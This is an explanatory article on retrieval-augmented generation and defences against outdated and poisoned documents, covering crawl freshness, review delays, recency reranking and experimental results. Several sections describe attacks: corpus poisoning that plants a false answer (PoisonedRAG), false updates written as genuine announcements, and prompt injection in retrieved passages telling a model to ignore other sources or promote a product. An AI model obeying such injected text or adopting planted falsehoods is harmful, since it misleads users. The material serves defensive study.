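# Retrieval systems for language models that resist outdated and poisoned documents

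## What retrieval does and how documents mislead a model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from the question and the documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the method under this name. Bing's search answers, Google's AI Overviews, the answer engine Perplexity and many companies' internal assistants now rely on it.

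Errors in the retrieved documents carry over into the model's answers. Some documents are outdated, and others contain falsehoods that somebody planted. The obvious remedies conflict because a system that readily accepts new information will also accept false updates, and making it more resistant to change will cause it to keep repeating old facts.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks, "Who is the chief executive of company X?" Before the question arrives, the operator (whoever runs the system) has assembled a corpus, the collection of documents from which the system can retrieve. For company X, it might include press releases, news stories, annual reports and an encyclopaedia article. Software has also cut each document into passages, the units of text that the system retrieves and shows to the model. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million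 passages of 100 words each. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, a study of conflicting search results, used overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each window began 256 tokens after the previous one, so a sentence cut off at the end of one window usually appears whole in the next.

Cutting documents into passages can remove context that a model needs. A news story may have its date in the first line and the chief executive's name in the ninth paragraph, so the passage with the name has no date. Cattan and colleagues found a related problem with the question "When did Toyota first come?" Short search snippets gave the years 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seem contradictory, but the full articles showed that they referred to different events in the company's history.

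Next an encoder, which is a neural network trained for the purpose, turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages about similar things get similar vectors. When the question comes in, an encoder turns that into a vector as well, and the retriever, the component that finds candidate passages, looks for the passages whose vectors lie nearest. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the step in a form close to this:

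R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(pᵢ)) },  i = 1, …, N

Here q is the question, D the corpus of N passages, E the encoder and σ a measure of similarity. Topₖ keeps the k passages with the highest scores; Lewis and colleagues trained their models with k at 5 or 10. A common choice for σ is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. With vectors of two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage about the chief executive at (0.6, 0.8) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage about the company canteen at (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the retriever does not return it.

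That formula doesn't account for when a passage was written, who wrote it, or whether it is true. "Smith is chief executive of X" and "Jones is chief executive of X" differ by one word, and their vectors will be close together. Lewis and colleagues started from Dense Passage Retriever, an existing retriever trained to find passages containing the answers to quiz and search questions. A high score from such a retriever means that the passage looks like text that answers the question, whichever answer it gives.

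The encoder processed the passages before anyone asked about company X, so the comparison is rough. Many systems therefore add a reranker, which takes the best candidates, reads each one alongside the question and reorders them. This is too slow for millions of passages but practical for a few dozen. The system then combines the selected passages, the question and the operator's instructions into one text, the prompt, and the model writes its answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, context assembly, generation, and the response along with any later repair.

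In one version of the original design, the model answered from each passage separately, and the system combined the results:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the k retrieved passages. The first factor is the weight the retriever assigns to a passage, and the second is the probability that the model gives the answer after reading it. Systems that paste all the passages into one prompt no longer compute this sum, but it is still a good guide to how a passage gains influence, because the retriever has to pick the passage and the model has to draw the answer from it.

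Some newer systems search the live web instead of a prepared corpus. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes agents that break a question into many web searches, read the results, search again and compile a report. The operator of a fixed corpus knows the sources in advance and can limit who writes to them, but a deep-research agent may draw on a forum thread where anyone can comment.

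### Why systems retrieve

A language model can often name a company's chief executive without retrieving any documents. The knowledge it gained in training is its model memory. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Model memory stops at a cutoff date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page says the model was released on September 1, 2026 and that its reliable knowledge ends in June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026. If company X changed its chief executive in July 2026, neither model learned of it in training.

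Most operators can't retrain a large model for every such change, but they can easily add a document to a corpus. Lewis and colleagues built one index (the searchable store of vectors) from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a 2018 copy. They asked about 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates, using the form "Who is {position}?" To switch the system from one year to the other, they replaced the index without changing the model. Retrieval can also reach private documents that were never in the training data, and it lets readers trace an answer back to its source.

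Lewis and colleagues called their index "human-writable" and counted this as a strength, since an editor can update the system's knowledge by changing text. It also means that an attacker only has to change text to corrupt that knowledge.

### When the sources disagree

A system that retrieves documents has more than one source of information, and those sources can conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between a passage and the model's memory, conflicts between passages, and conflicts within the model's memory, where the model gives different answers to two wordings of the same question.

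Updated information is a common cause of conflict between a retrieved passage and a model's memory, according to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025). In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) point out that operators often use one instruction to decide both whether the model should check the passage and which source it should follow if the two disagree. Suppose the model's memory gives Smith as the answer to a question and the passage gives Jones. A model that always follows the passage will answer Jones, even if that is wrong, while one that always follows its memory will answer Smith and miss every change since its training cutoff, which defeats the purpose of retrieval. Checking offers limited protection because a model can check that a passage is relevant, coherent and sufficient to answer the question, but a well-written false passage meets all three criteria. Lai and Huang describe two opposite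 failures, in which the model either adopts a false passage's claim or withholds an answer that a true passage supports.

Between passages there are more ways to differ, and some of them are harmless. Cattan and colleagues sort search results into five categories and propose a response to each:

| Relation between the passages | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| The answers are equivalent | Answer plainly |
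| The answers differ but are compatible | Merge them |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | Report the debate neutrally |
| Some passages are out of date | Prefer the most recent information |
| Some passages are false or misleading | Disregard them |

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, use six types of conflict and also distinguish change over time from misinformation. These two types matter most for a question about a chief executive. A model may need to accept a passage with a new name if the company has a new chief executive, but reject it if the name is misinformation. Cattan and colleagues object to earlier methods that assume the type of conflict is known in advance. Their objection matters here because a planted falsehood can be presented as news.

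### Four faults

An *outdated document* is a genuine document whose claim was true when its author wrote it but no longer applies. A 2023 article that names Smith becomes outdated on the day Smith leaves, without an attacker or anyone else changing it. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, search results gave the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage as 35, 37 or 38, depending on the date of the result. Outdated documents make answers measurably worse.

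An *honest error* is a claim that was never true, though nobody meant to deceive. In another of Cattan and colleagues' examples, a page says that the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* came out on May 30, 2017. The season began on April 4 and ended on May 30, so the writer probably mistook the last date for the first. Cattan and colleagues classify this as misinformation, which they define by falsity, regardless of intent. Intent still matters for defence, because honest errors have no target and their writers don't revise them to get past a filter.

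A *poisoned document* is one that somebody inserts or alters to make the system give a wrong answer. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer for the system to give, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", who was then the head of Apple. The document must meet two conditions, which match the two factors in the sum above. It must rank among the k passages that the retriever returns, and the model must produce the attacker's answer when it reads the document. The attacker needs no access to the model, and a few such documents can be enough in a corpus of millions.

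A *prompt injection* puts instructions into the retrieved text instead of false evidence. The passage tells the model what to do, such as to ignore the other passages or recommend a product, and need not make any claim about company X. This can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the retrieved text through the same channel. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls the attack *indirect* because it comes from a third party through material that the system reads. NIST lists poisoning a RAG corpus under the same heading, while Tran and colleagues separate misleading evidence from text that carries instructions.

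Instructions in retrieved passages should be treated separately from false evidence because the defences differ. An operator can forbid the model to obey anything in a retrieved passage and lose very little. That rule is clear but difficult to enforce, and NIST warns that current mitigations do not give full protection. No such rule exists for false evidence, because retrieval would be pointless if the model could not believe anything in the passages.

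### Nine passages against one

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages for the question about company X. Nine name Smith as chief executive. The tenth has the most recent date and says that Jones has succeeded Smith.

This set could have arisen in two ways. The board may have replaced Smith last week, in which case the nine passages are outdated and the tenth is a *genuine update*, a document that correctly reports that a fact has changed. Or Smith may still run the company, in which case the tenth is a *false update*, a poisoned document that presents a falsehood as a recent change.

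| The system's answer | If Jones has replaced Smith | If Smith is still in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Correct | Accepts an invented change |
| Smith | Misses a real change | Correct |
| No answer | Leaves a real change unreported | Withholds a true answer |

Simple rules for resolving the conflict prevent one kind of error but allow another. A majority vote gives Smith. It resists a single false update, but it also misses a real succession until at least six of the ten passages name Jones, since only a minority of passages reflect a real change at first. Choosing the newest passage gives Jones on the first day, but an attacker can get the same result by putting a recent date on a false passage. The model's memory is a poor tie-breaker because the model probably learned Smith's name from documents of the same period as the nine passages. Its agreement with them is therefore little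 evidence about what happened last week.

Choosing a different rule doesn't remove the difficulty, because an attacker can write, word for word, the announcement that the company would have issued. The ten texts are then the same whether the change is real or invented, so a system that looks only at them must treat both cases alike. If it answers "Jones" with probability p, it accepts an invented change with probability p and fails to report a real one with probability 1 − p. These error rates always add up to 1, so a new prompt or a more cautious model can change p but not the sum. Clumsy forgeries are easier to detect from their wording, but to detect a good one the system needs information from outside the ten texts, such as who published the tenth passage or whether the company's own website also reports the change.

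Without such information, the better answer depends on the stakes. Let g be the share of lone reports like this one that are genuine, m the harm from missing a real change, and a the harm from accepting an invented one. "Jones" is the better answer when g × m is greater than (1 − g) × a. Suppose nine in ten such reports are genuine and a false acceptance does twenty times as much harm as a miss, as it might in a system that approves payments. If m is 1, the two sides are 0.9 and 2, so the system should stay with "Smith". In a news digest where the two errors do equal harm, they are 0.9 and 0.1, so "Jones" is better. But g can fall, because attackers who learn that a system accepts lone reports have more reason to write them.

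A filter that rejected every report of change would get a perfect score on a test containing only false updates, but it would miss every real change. In the following sections, each defense is therefore judged by how often the system misses a real change and how often it accepts an invented one.

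## Keeping the collection current

Some of the nine passages that name Smith may be outdated only in the operator's corpus. If company X put Jones on its leadership page on Tuesday and the operator last copied that page on Monday, the system will keep retrieving the old version. Copying the page more often fixes this, and the operator doesn't have to judge who is right. It doesn't help with a 2023 news story that names Smith, because the newspaper will probably never edit the story and even a perfect copy will be outdated.

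### How a copy falls behind its source

Search engines have faced this problem since the 1990s. Their crawlers, the programs that visit web pages and copy them, can make only so many visits a day and usually detect changes to a page by visiting it. Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, defined two measures of how current a collection is. Freshness is the share of stored pages that match their sources at a given moment, so a collection with 15 of 20 pages matching has a freshness of 0.75. Age is zero while a copy matches its source, and after that it is the time since the source changed.

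Suppose a page changes at random, on average r times a day, and the crawler copies it every I days. The chance that the copy still matches t days after a visit is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the time between two visits gives the expected freshness:

F = (1/I) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rI)) / (rI)

For a page that changes once every 30 days and is visited weekly, rI is 7/30, or about 0.23, and F is about 0.89. The average age is only about six hours because age counts as zero whenever the copy is right. In the 11% of the time when the copy is wrong, it has been wrong for 2.4 days on average.

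High freshness requires crawling pages much more often than they change. An average of one visit per change gives a freshness of 0.63, because some changes come in quick succession and others come just after the crawler has left. A freshness of 0.8 takes a little over two visits per change, and 0.95 takes about ten.

Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption of random change by crawling about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted curve. Daily crawls can't reveal patterns within a day, but *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites a study in which most pages changed during US working hours. Many of the changes that matter to a question-answering system also follow events whose dates are known in advance,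 such as elections and annual meetings, so an operator can schedule a crawl for the morning after.

### Dividing the visits

It seems natural to visit pages in proportion to how often they change, but this can be badly wrong. Take two pages, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once a day, and a crawler that can make one visit a day in total. The formula gives:

| Use of the daily visit | Fast page | Slow page | Average freshness |
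|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fast page | 0.11 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Each page every second day | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Always the slow page | 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

A strictly proportional schedule, with nine visits in ten going to the fast page, achieves 0.10. A new copy of the fast page stays correct for 2 hours and 40 minutes on average, while a new copy of the slow page stays correct for a day, so a visit to the slow page gives nine times as much correct time.

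Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that visiting every page equally often keeps a collection fresher than visiting pages in proportion to how often they change, whatever the mix of change rates. For five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with five visits a day to divide among them, the best schedule is 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 visits a day, so the fastest-changing page is never visited. Using rough change rates from their 1999 crawl, they predicted that 100 million pages, each visited once a month on average, would have a freshness of 0.12 with proportional visits, 0.57 with equal visits and 0.62 with the best schedule.

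An abandoned page may be the one that users ask about most. Azar, Horvitz and colleagues (2018), in *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling*, therefore weighted each page by how often users request it. They first let the crawler choose pages at random, each at its own rate. A page that gets v visits a day then has a freshness of v/(v + r), and with a request weight w for each page, the goal is to maximise the sum of w × v/(v + r). The solution is

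v = √(wr/λ) − r  if w/r is greater than λ, and otherwise v = 0

where the total number of visits available determines the cutoff λ. Their algorithm finds the best rates for a large collection in little more time than it takes to sort the pages. Turning those rates into a fixed rotation reached 99% of the optimum in their experiments. In the two-page example, the fast page starts to earn visits once users request it more than 2.25 times as often as the slow one.

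Google's *Optimize your crawl budget* describes similar factors in current practice. Google tends to crawl popular pages more often, tries to revisit pages often enough to pick up changes, and limits its visits to what each site's servers can handle.

For a retrieval system, w could be the number of answers that draw on a page, multiplied by the harm of getting such an answer wrong. The retriever will keep returning the old copy of an abandoned page long after the last visit, so the operator should either remove the page from the index or have the system read it live. If the operator can do neither, minimising age is safer than maximising freshness. In the five-page example, the best schedule for age abandons no page and visits each one between 0.84 and 1.09 times a day.

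### Change notices and modification dates

A crawler wastes fewer visits if publishers report their changes. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert et al., 2025) cites an estimate that up to 53% of major search engines' crawling traffic goes to pages that haven't changed. One way to report changes is through a sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages and can include the date each was last modified.

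Sitemap notices of page changes are unreliable. Busa-Fekete and colleagues checked notices that were assumed to be perfect in an earlier dataset. Fewer than one in five matched a real change (a precision below 0.2), and more than half of the changes had no notice (a recall below 0.5). This is partly because publishers and crawlers use different definitions of a change. A corrected typo or a new advertisement, for example, changes the page but not the answers that depend on it.

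A crawler can still use poor notices if it gives them the right weight. In the model of Busa-Fekete and colleagues, the probability that a copy still matches t days after the last visit, with n notices received since then, is

e^(−(1 − recall) × r × t) × (1 − precision)ⁿ

If a page changes every 30 days on average, the probability that the stored copy is still current a week after the last visit is 0.79 without any notice system. With notices that have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.5, the probability is 0.89 after a week with no notice and 0.71 after a week with one. A single notice therefore justifies visiting the page a little sooner, but not putting it ahead of every other page. In simulations, a crawler that treated every notice as correct did worse as the number of pages grew, because false notices drew visits away from other pages. A crawler that took the notices' error rates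 into account did better in almost every case.

Notices also let outsiders influence the crawler. For years anyone could submit a sitemap to Google without proving a connection to the site. According to Google's *Sitemaps ping endpoint is going away* (2023), the vast majority of these submissions led to spam, and the company closed the service. IndexNow, a newer notification protocol used by several search engines, requires a key. Under IndexNow's *Documentation for search engines*, an engine must verify the sender's authority over the page and then pass the notice to the other engines within ten seconds. The key shows that the sender controls the site, not that the new text is true. A notice should therefore prompt an earlier visit but not affect whether the system accepts what the crawler finds.

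Modification dates need similar care. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On lastmod Tag In XML Sitemap* reports that, according to Microsoft's Bing, 18% of sitemaps had incorrectly set dates. Google's *Build and submit a sitemap* says Google uses these dates only when they are "consistently and verifiably" accurate, and ignores the priority and change frequency fields. An operator can apply the same test by comparing the stated date with what the crawler found on earlier visits.

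A crawler can check whether a page has changed without downloading it again. It sends back the version label it received last time, and if the page is the same, the server replies "Not Modified" and the crawler keeps its copy. Few sites support this. *Crawling December* (Google, 2024) reports that 0.017% of the company's fetches could use a stored copy. Operators will usually have to download the page and compare the text themselves.

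### The price of checking new copies

So far each new copy has entered use at once, which means that a poisoned document does too. An operator can hold new copies for d days while somebody, or some program, checks them for signs of tampering. The copy in use is then always d days older than it would otherwise have been, and each of those days gives the source another chance to change. Freshness becomes

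F = e^(−rd) × (1 − e^(−rI)) / (rI)

For the page that changes every 30 days and gets a weekly visit, a two-day delay lowers freshness from 0.89 to about 0.83. Average age doubles, from about six hours to nearly thirteen. To get back to 0.89, the crawler would have to visit every 2.9 days instead of every seven. Beyond a certain point extra visits don't help, because even with continuous copying freshness can't exceed e^(−rd). This limit depends heavily on how fast the source changes:

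| Average time between changes | 1-hour delay | 2-day delay | 14-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 30 days | over 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 7 days | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 1 day | 0.96 | 0.14 | under 0.01 |

Holding every document for the same length of time while it is checked is a poor choice. A two-week delay does little harm for an encyclopaedia article that changes once a year, but it makes a daily price list useless.

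The right delay also depends on who publishes the document and how much harm waiting does. As in the choice between Smith and Jones, g is the share of reports that are genuine, here for a single source, and a is the harm from accepting an invented change. Let c be the share of invented changes that the check catches, and h the harm from each day that a genuine change stays out of use. If the check never rejects a genuine change, holding the document is worthwhile when

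(1 − g) × c × a > g × h × d

With the earlier values of 0.9 for g and 20 for a, and a check that catches half of the false reports, the left side is 1. With a two-day hold and h at 0.1, the right side is 0.18, so the operator should wait. If each lost day does ten times as much harm, as it might with a product recall, the right side is 1.8 and the operator should add the report immediately. For a source whose reports are genuine 999 times in 1,000, the left side falls to 0.01, and the operator should add even the less urgent report immediately. These inputs are guesses for most systems, and c is especially hard to know, but the comparison still shows which sources deserve a reviewer's time.

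The operator should decide in advance which topics and sources are urgent, because if a document's wording could shorten its delay, attackers would present false updates as emergencies. While the new version of a page is on hold, the system can tell users that the page has changed and the new version is awaiting review. An attacker who alters the page can then trigger a warning but not a wrong answer. When the hold ends, the crawler can fetch the page again and discard the held copy if the publisher has undone the edit.

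### Updating the index

An approved copy of a page has no effect until its passages are in the index. The software has to split the new text into passages, encode them, and remove the old version's vectors. If it adds the new passages without deleting the old ones, the retriever can give the model conflicting passages from two versions of the same page, even though the publisher has replaced one with the other.

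A small edit can require new vectors for a whole article. If passages are 100 words long and an editor adds ten words at the top of a 3,000-word article, every later boundary moves by ten words and all 30 or so passages need new vectors. Cutting at headings or paragraphs limits the update to the part that changed. Overlapping windows put most sentences into two passages, so the software must replace both when a sentence changes. It is safest to prepare all the new passages first and then switch the whole document over in one step, so that no search returns a mixture of versions. Changing the encoder takes even more work, because vectors from two different encoders aren't comparable and the operator has to process the entire corpus again.

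Time spent in these queues counts towards d, as review time does. An operator who reviews a page in an hour but rebuilds the index every Sunday has an average delay of three and a half days.

### Caches and live sources

Systems that search the web may also be reading stored copies, sometimes without the operator's knowledge. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation warns that the tool stores copies of pages in a cache and so may not return the latest version. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a probable case. The writer asked Claude about a limit in the messaging service Slack. Claude cited the correct official page but answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters, while the page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Switching models and repeating the research didn't help, which is consistent with every attempt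 reading the same stored copy. Newer versions of the tool have a setting that bypasses the cache.

Settings with the same name can behave differently from one provider to another. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, `external_web_access` is on by default and gives the model live access, and turning it off restricts the model to stored results. Amazon's Bedrock service has the same setting and default, but according to AWS's *Web Search* documentation, all retrieval there currently comes from Amazon's own snapshot of the web, even when the customer has permitted external access. An operator who moves a system from OpenAI to Bedrock could therefore lose live results even if the request stays the same.

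Some providers use stored copies of web pages as a security measure. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that Lockdown Mode limits browsing to cached content so that an attacker can't use web requests to send out a user's private data. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) compares the search modes of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It rates the risk of prompt injection as minimal with cached pages and low when a server must approve each live page, though these ratings are a commentator's judgment rather than measurements. A cached page can also contain a falsehood that the publisher has since removed.

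Reading the source live removes both the wait for the next visit and the review delay. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how many questions need the page. Keeping a stored copy at a freshness of 0.95 takes about ten visits per change, so a page that changes daily needs about ten visits a day. If fewer than ten questions a day depend on that page, fetching it for each question takes fewer visits and always gets the current version. No practical schedule can keep up with facts that change by the minute. For sports, weather and finance, OpenAI's search tool draws on real-time feeds.

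But the text of a live page isn't checked before it reaches the model, so the operator has to choose the source carefully. OpenAI's tool accepts a list of up to 100 permitted domains. For the question about company X, the system could take background from the index and read the company's own leadership page when the question is asked. It should keep a timestamped copy of what it read, because the page may have changed by the time anyone investigates a wrong answer.

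## Choosing evidence that still applies

The 2023 story that names Smith is outdated, but the operator may want to keep it because somebody may ask who ran company X in 2023. So the system has to find passages whose claims hold at the time each question is about.

Similarity scores do little to distinguish current passages from outdated ones, because changing one name in a passage barely changes its vector. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared pairs of statements about the same fact. The average similarity was 0.81 when the two statements contradicted each other and 0.80 when one restated the other.

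### What one outdated passage does to an answer

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a question set built from facts that had really changed. Its software compares monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, starting with June and July 2024, to find sentences that editors altered. Some edits only improve the wording, so a small language model trained on 2,000 hand-checked pairs picks out the factual changes. Another model then writes a question with one current and one outdated answer, and the old and new sentences serve as evidence. The set has 96,124 questions, of which the experiments used 10,000.

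In one experiment, the model received a passage with the current answer and two passages on similar subjects that didn't answer the question. Adding a single outdated passage had these effects:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% → 81% | 4% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% → 69% | 5% → 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% → 54% | 4% → 20% |

In the remaining cases the model gave no answer. The extra length wasn't the problem, since adding four irrelevant passages lowered the largest model's score by less than half a point. Missing dates weren't the problem either. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage's last change, and an instruction to prefer the latest information.

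Sorting the passages by date helped one model and hurt another. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 70B answered 90% of questions correctly when the newer passage came first and 75% when it came last, while Qwen 7B answered 42% and 70% correctly. An operator therefore has to test the order with each model they use. The outdated passages in these tests were earlier versions of the same article, so they resembled the current ones more closely than most old web pages would.

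### When the model already knew the answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) examines questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval. It collects 317 reversals from official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. In another, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision in 2024, ending four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

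The test gives the model one genuine document that supports the old answer. An answer counts as overturned only if the model was right without the document but fails to give the current answer with it. Ahmed and colleagues call this poisoning, although nobody has tampered with the document.

On the medical questions, a document labelled only with its year overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen 2.5 7B's, even though the prompt contained no instruction to trust it. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction turned 19 right answers into wrong ones and corrected none.

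An operator might well write such an instruction to make the system accept real changes, and it works for that purpose. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical documents with current ones, the models corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes, and no correct answer became wrong. But the models also readily followed documents whose advice no longer applied.

The damage varied by field. Under the same instruction, one outdated document overturned 91% of Llama 3.1 70B's correct answers in medicine but 17% in software. Larger models weren't consistently safer, and knowing a subject well gave little protection. Without retrieval, an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field. Adding one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, and, in the small software and policy samples,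 2 of 18 and 2 of 15.

### Publication dates and end dates

The old and new documents in these tests recommended different things, so a model might have reacted to a document's content as well as its age. To separate the two, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old recommendation ended. They gave each model the same old document, question and pair of possible answers twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The old answer was correct for the date before the recommendation changed, and the new answer was correct for the date after.

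The score is how often a model gave the old answer before the change, minus how often it did so afterwards. A score of 1 means the model always switched correctly, and 0 means the date made no difference overall.

| Model | Dates only | End date given in a sentence | End date given in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
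| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With only dates in the prompt, Qwen 72B made the right switch on 6 of the 50 items. It did so on all 50 when the prompt also stated when the evidence stopped applying.

The date on a 2015 document doesn't show when its advice stopped applying, so a model given only that date had to remember the reversal from training. A ten-year-old guideline may still be in force after one from last March has lapsed. The large models could compare two dates well once they had the right ones. The operator therefore needs to store the end date wherever a source gives one and supply it to the model.

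A model that labels a document as outdated can still answer incorrectly when given that document. In a separate test, Llama 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but when the prompt told it to follow those documents, it failed on 35 of the 53 questions it could answer unaided. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents (45%) as superseded, so a filter that relied on its labels would discard them.

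Ouyang and colleagues found a similar gap. Llama 70B answered wrongly 4% of the time when it correctly identified both the current passage and the outdated one, but 36% of the time when it correctly identified only the outdated one, perhaps because it then had no passage it could rely on.

### Scoring passages by age

Since models handle outdated passages poorly, it makes sense to rank them lower before the model reads them. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, tested a simple formula for this:

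score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age/h)

Here α is the weight on similarity, and h is the half-life, the number of days in which the recency term halves. Grofsky's default values are 0.7 for α and 14 days for h. Applied to two passages about company X, they give:

| Passage | Similarity | Age | Similarity part | Recency part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Smith | 0.82 | 140 days | 0.574 | 0.0003 | 0.57 |
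| Names Jones | 0.78 | 7 days | 0.546 | 0.212 | 0.76 |

Similarity alone would rank the Smith passage first. Adding the recency term puts the Jones passage well ahead, because the Smith passage is ten half-lives old and has almost no recency bonus left. The Smith passage would need a similarity of 1.08 to match the Jones passage's score, and the maximum is 1. Even with a weight of 0.7 on similarity, age can almost entirely determine the ranking of passages on the same topic.

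The half-life determines which ages the formula can tell apart. Suppose Jones replaced Smith 800 days ago, and a 700-day-old passage names Jones while a 1,000-day-old one names Smith. With a half-life of 14 days, both recency terms are practically zero, so the ranking depends on similarity. With a half-life of a year, the terms are 0.26 and 0.15, which gives the Jones passage an advantage equivalent to about 0.05 in similarity.

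The random-change model used for scheduling crawls offers a starting point for h. If a fact changes r times a day on average, the chance that it still holds halves every 0.69/r days. That is about 21 days for a price that changes monthly, and about three and a half years for a job whose holder changes every five years. A single half-life for the whole corpus will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

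The software should also measure a document's age from its publication date. If the crawler fetches the 2023 story again today and the software counts from that visit, it will treat the story's mention of Smith as new.

Ahmed and colleagues measured how much such a formula improves the answers. Their reranker took the four most similar documents and gave equal weight to similarity and to the document's year, plus a small bonus for explicit language about one rule replacing another. The index held one current and two outdated documents for each question. With correct dates, the failure rates were:

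| Field and model | Similarity only | With the reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The gains range from 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four are statistically significant. They are worth having, but more than half of the answers still failed. Without dates, three of the four combinations improved by 1 to 4 points and the other got slightly worse. With incorrect dates, which an attacker could supply, the reranker never chose the current document in any field, which is worse than ignoring dates.

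### When the newest passage never reaches the reranker

A reranker can only reorder the passages it receives. Grofsky tested this with 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities from a US government database and five queries, such as "latest SQL injection vulnerabilities". The goal was to get the newest relevant record into the top ten. Its rank among all 4,500 records was:

| Topic | Similarity only | α = 0.7 | α = 0.3 |
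|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 50 | 6 | 3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 90 | 5 | 2 |
| Buffer overflow | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| Remote code execution | 439 | 57 | 25 |
| Privilege escalation | 2,173 | 314 | 104 |

Ranking by similarity alone never put the newest record in the top ten. Adding the recency term to every record's score put it there for two or three of the five queries, depending on α. But a typical system scores only a short list of the most similar passages. With a list of 50, the newest record would have reached the reranker for only one query, and no recency weight could have helped with the other four. The first report about Jones could miss the list in the same way if hundreds of articles about Smith rank above it.

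One remedy is to retrieve a second list of only recent passages and give the reranker both lists. Raising the recency weight works less well because it also brings in recent passages that are off topic. The share of relevant records in the top ten fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% at α = 0.7 and 68% at α = 0.3.

The test used only five queries, and the best settings differ between collections. On 849,579 log-on records, Grofsky's default settings never found the newest relevant event, while α = 0.3 with a three-day half-life found it for both queries tried. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns that sorting all retrieved statements by recency can sacrifice relevance, and that a model told to favour recent statements can still choose the wrong value.

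### Questions about the past

A recency bonus makes it harder to find the right answer to a question like "Who ran company X in 2019?" At Grofsky's default settings, a passage published today outranks one from 2019 even if the newer passage's similarity score is 0.42 lower. For a question whose answer doesn't change, such as the boiling point of a metal, the bonus may replace a good older reference work with a weaker new page.

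Favoring recent documents can remove correct answers from the search results, even when every question is about the present. When Ouyang and colleagues added an age penalty to a keyword search engine, the share of questions with an outdated document among the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a document containing the current answer also fell, from 87% to 70%. A page can remain correct for years without being edited, and an age penalty can then rank it below newer pages.

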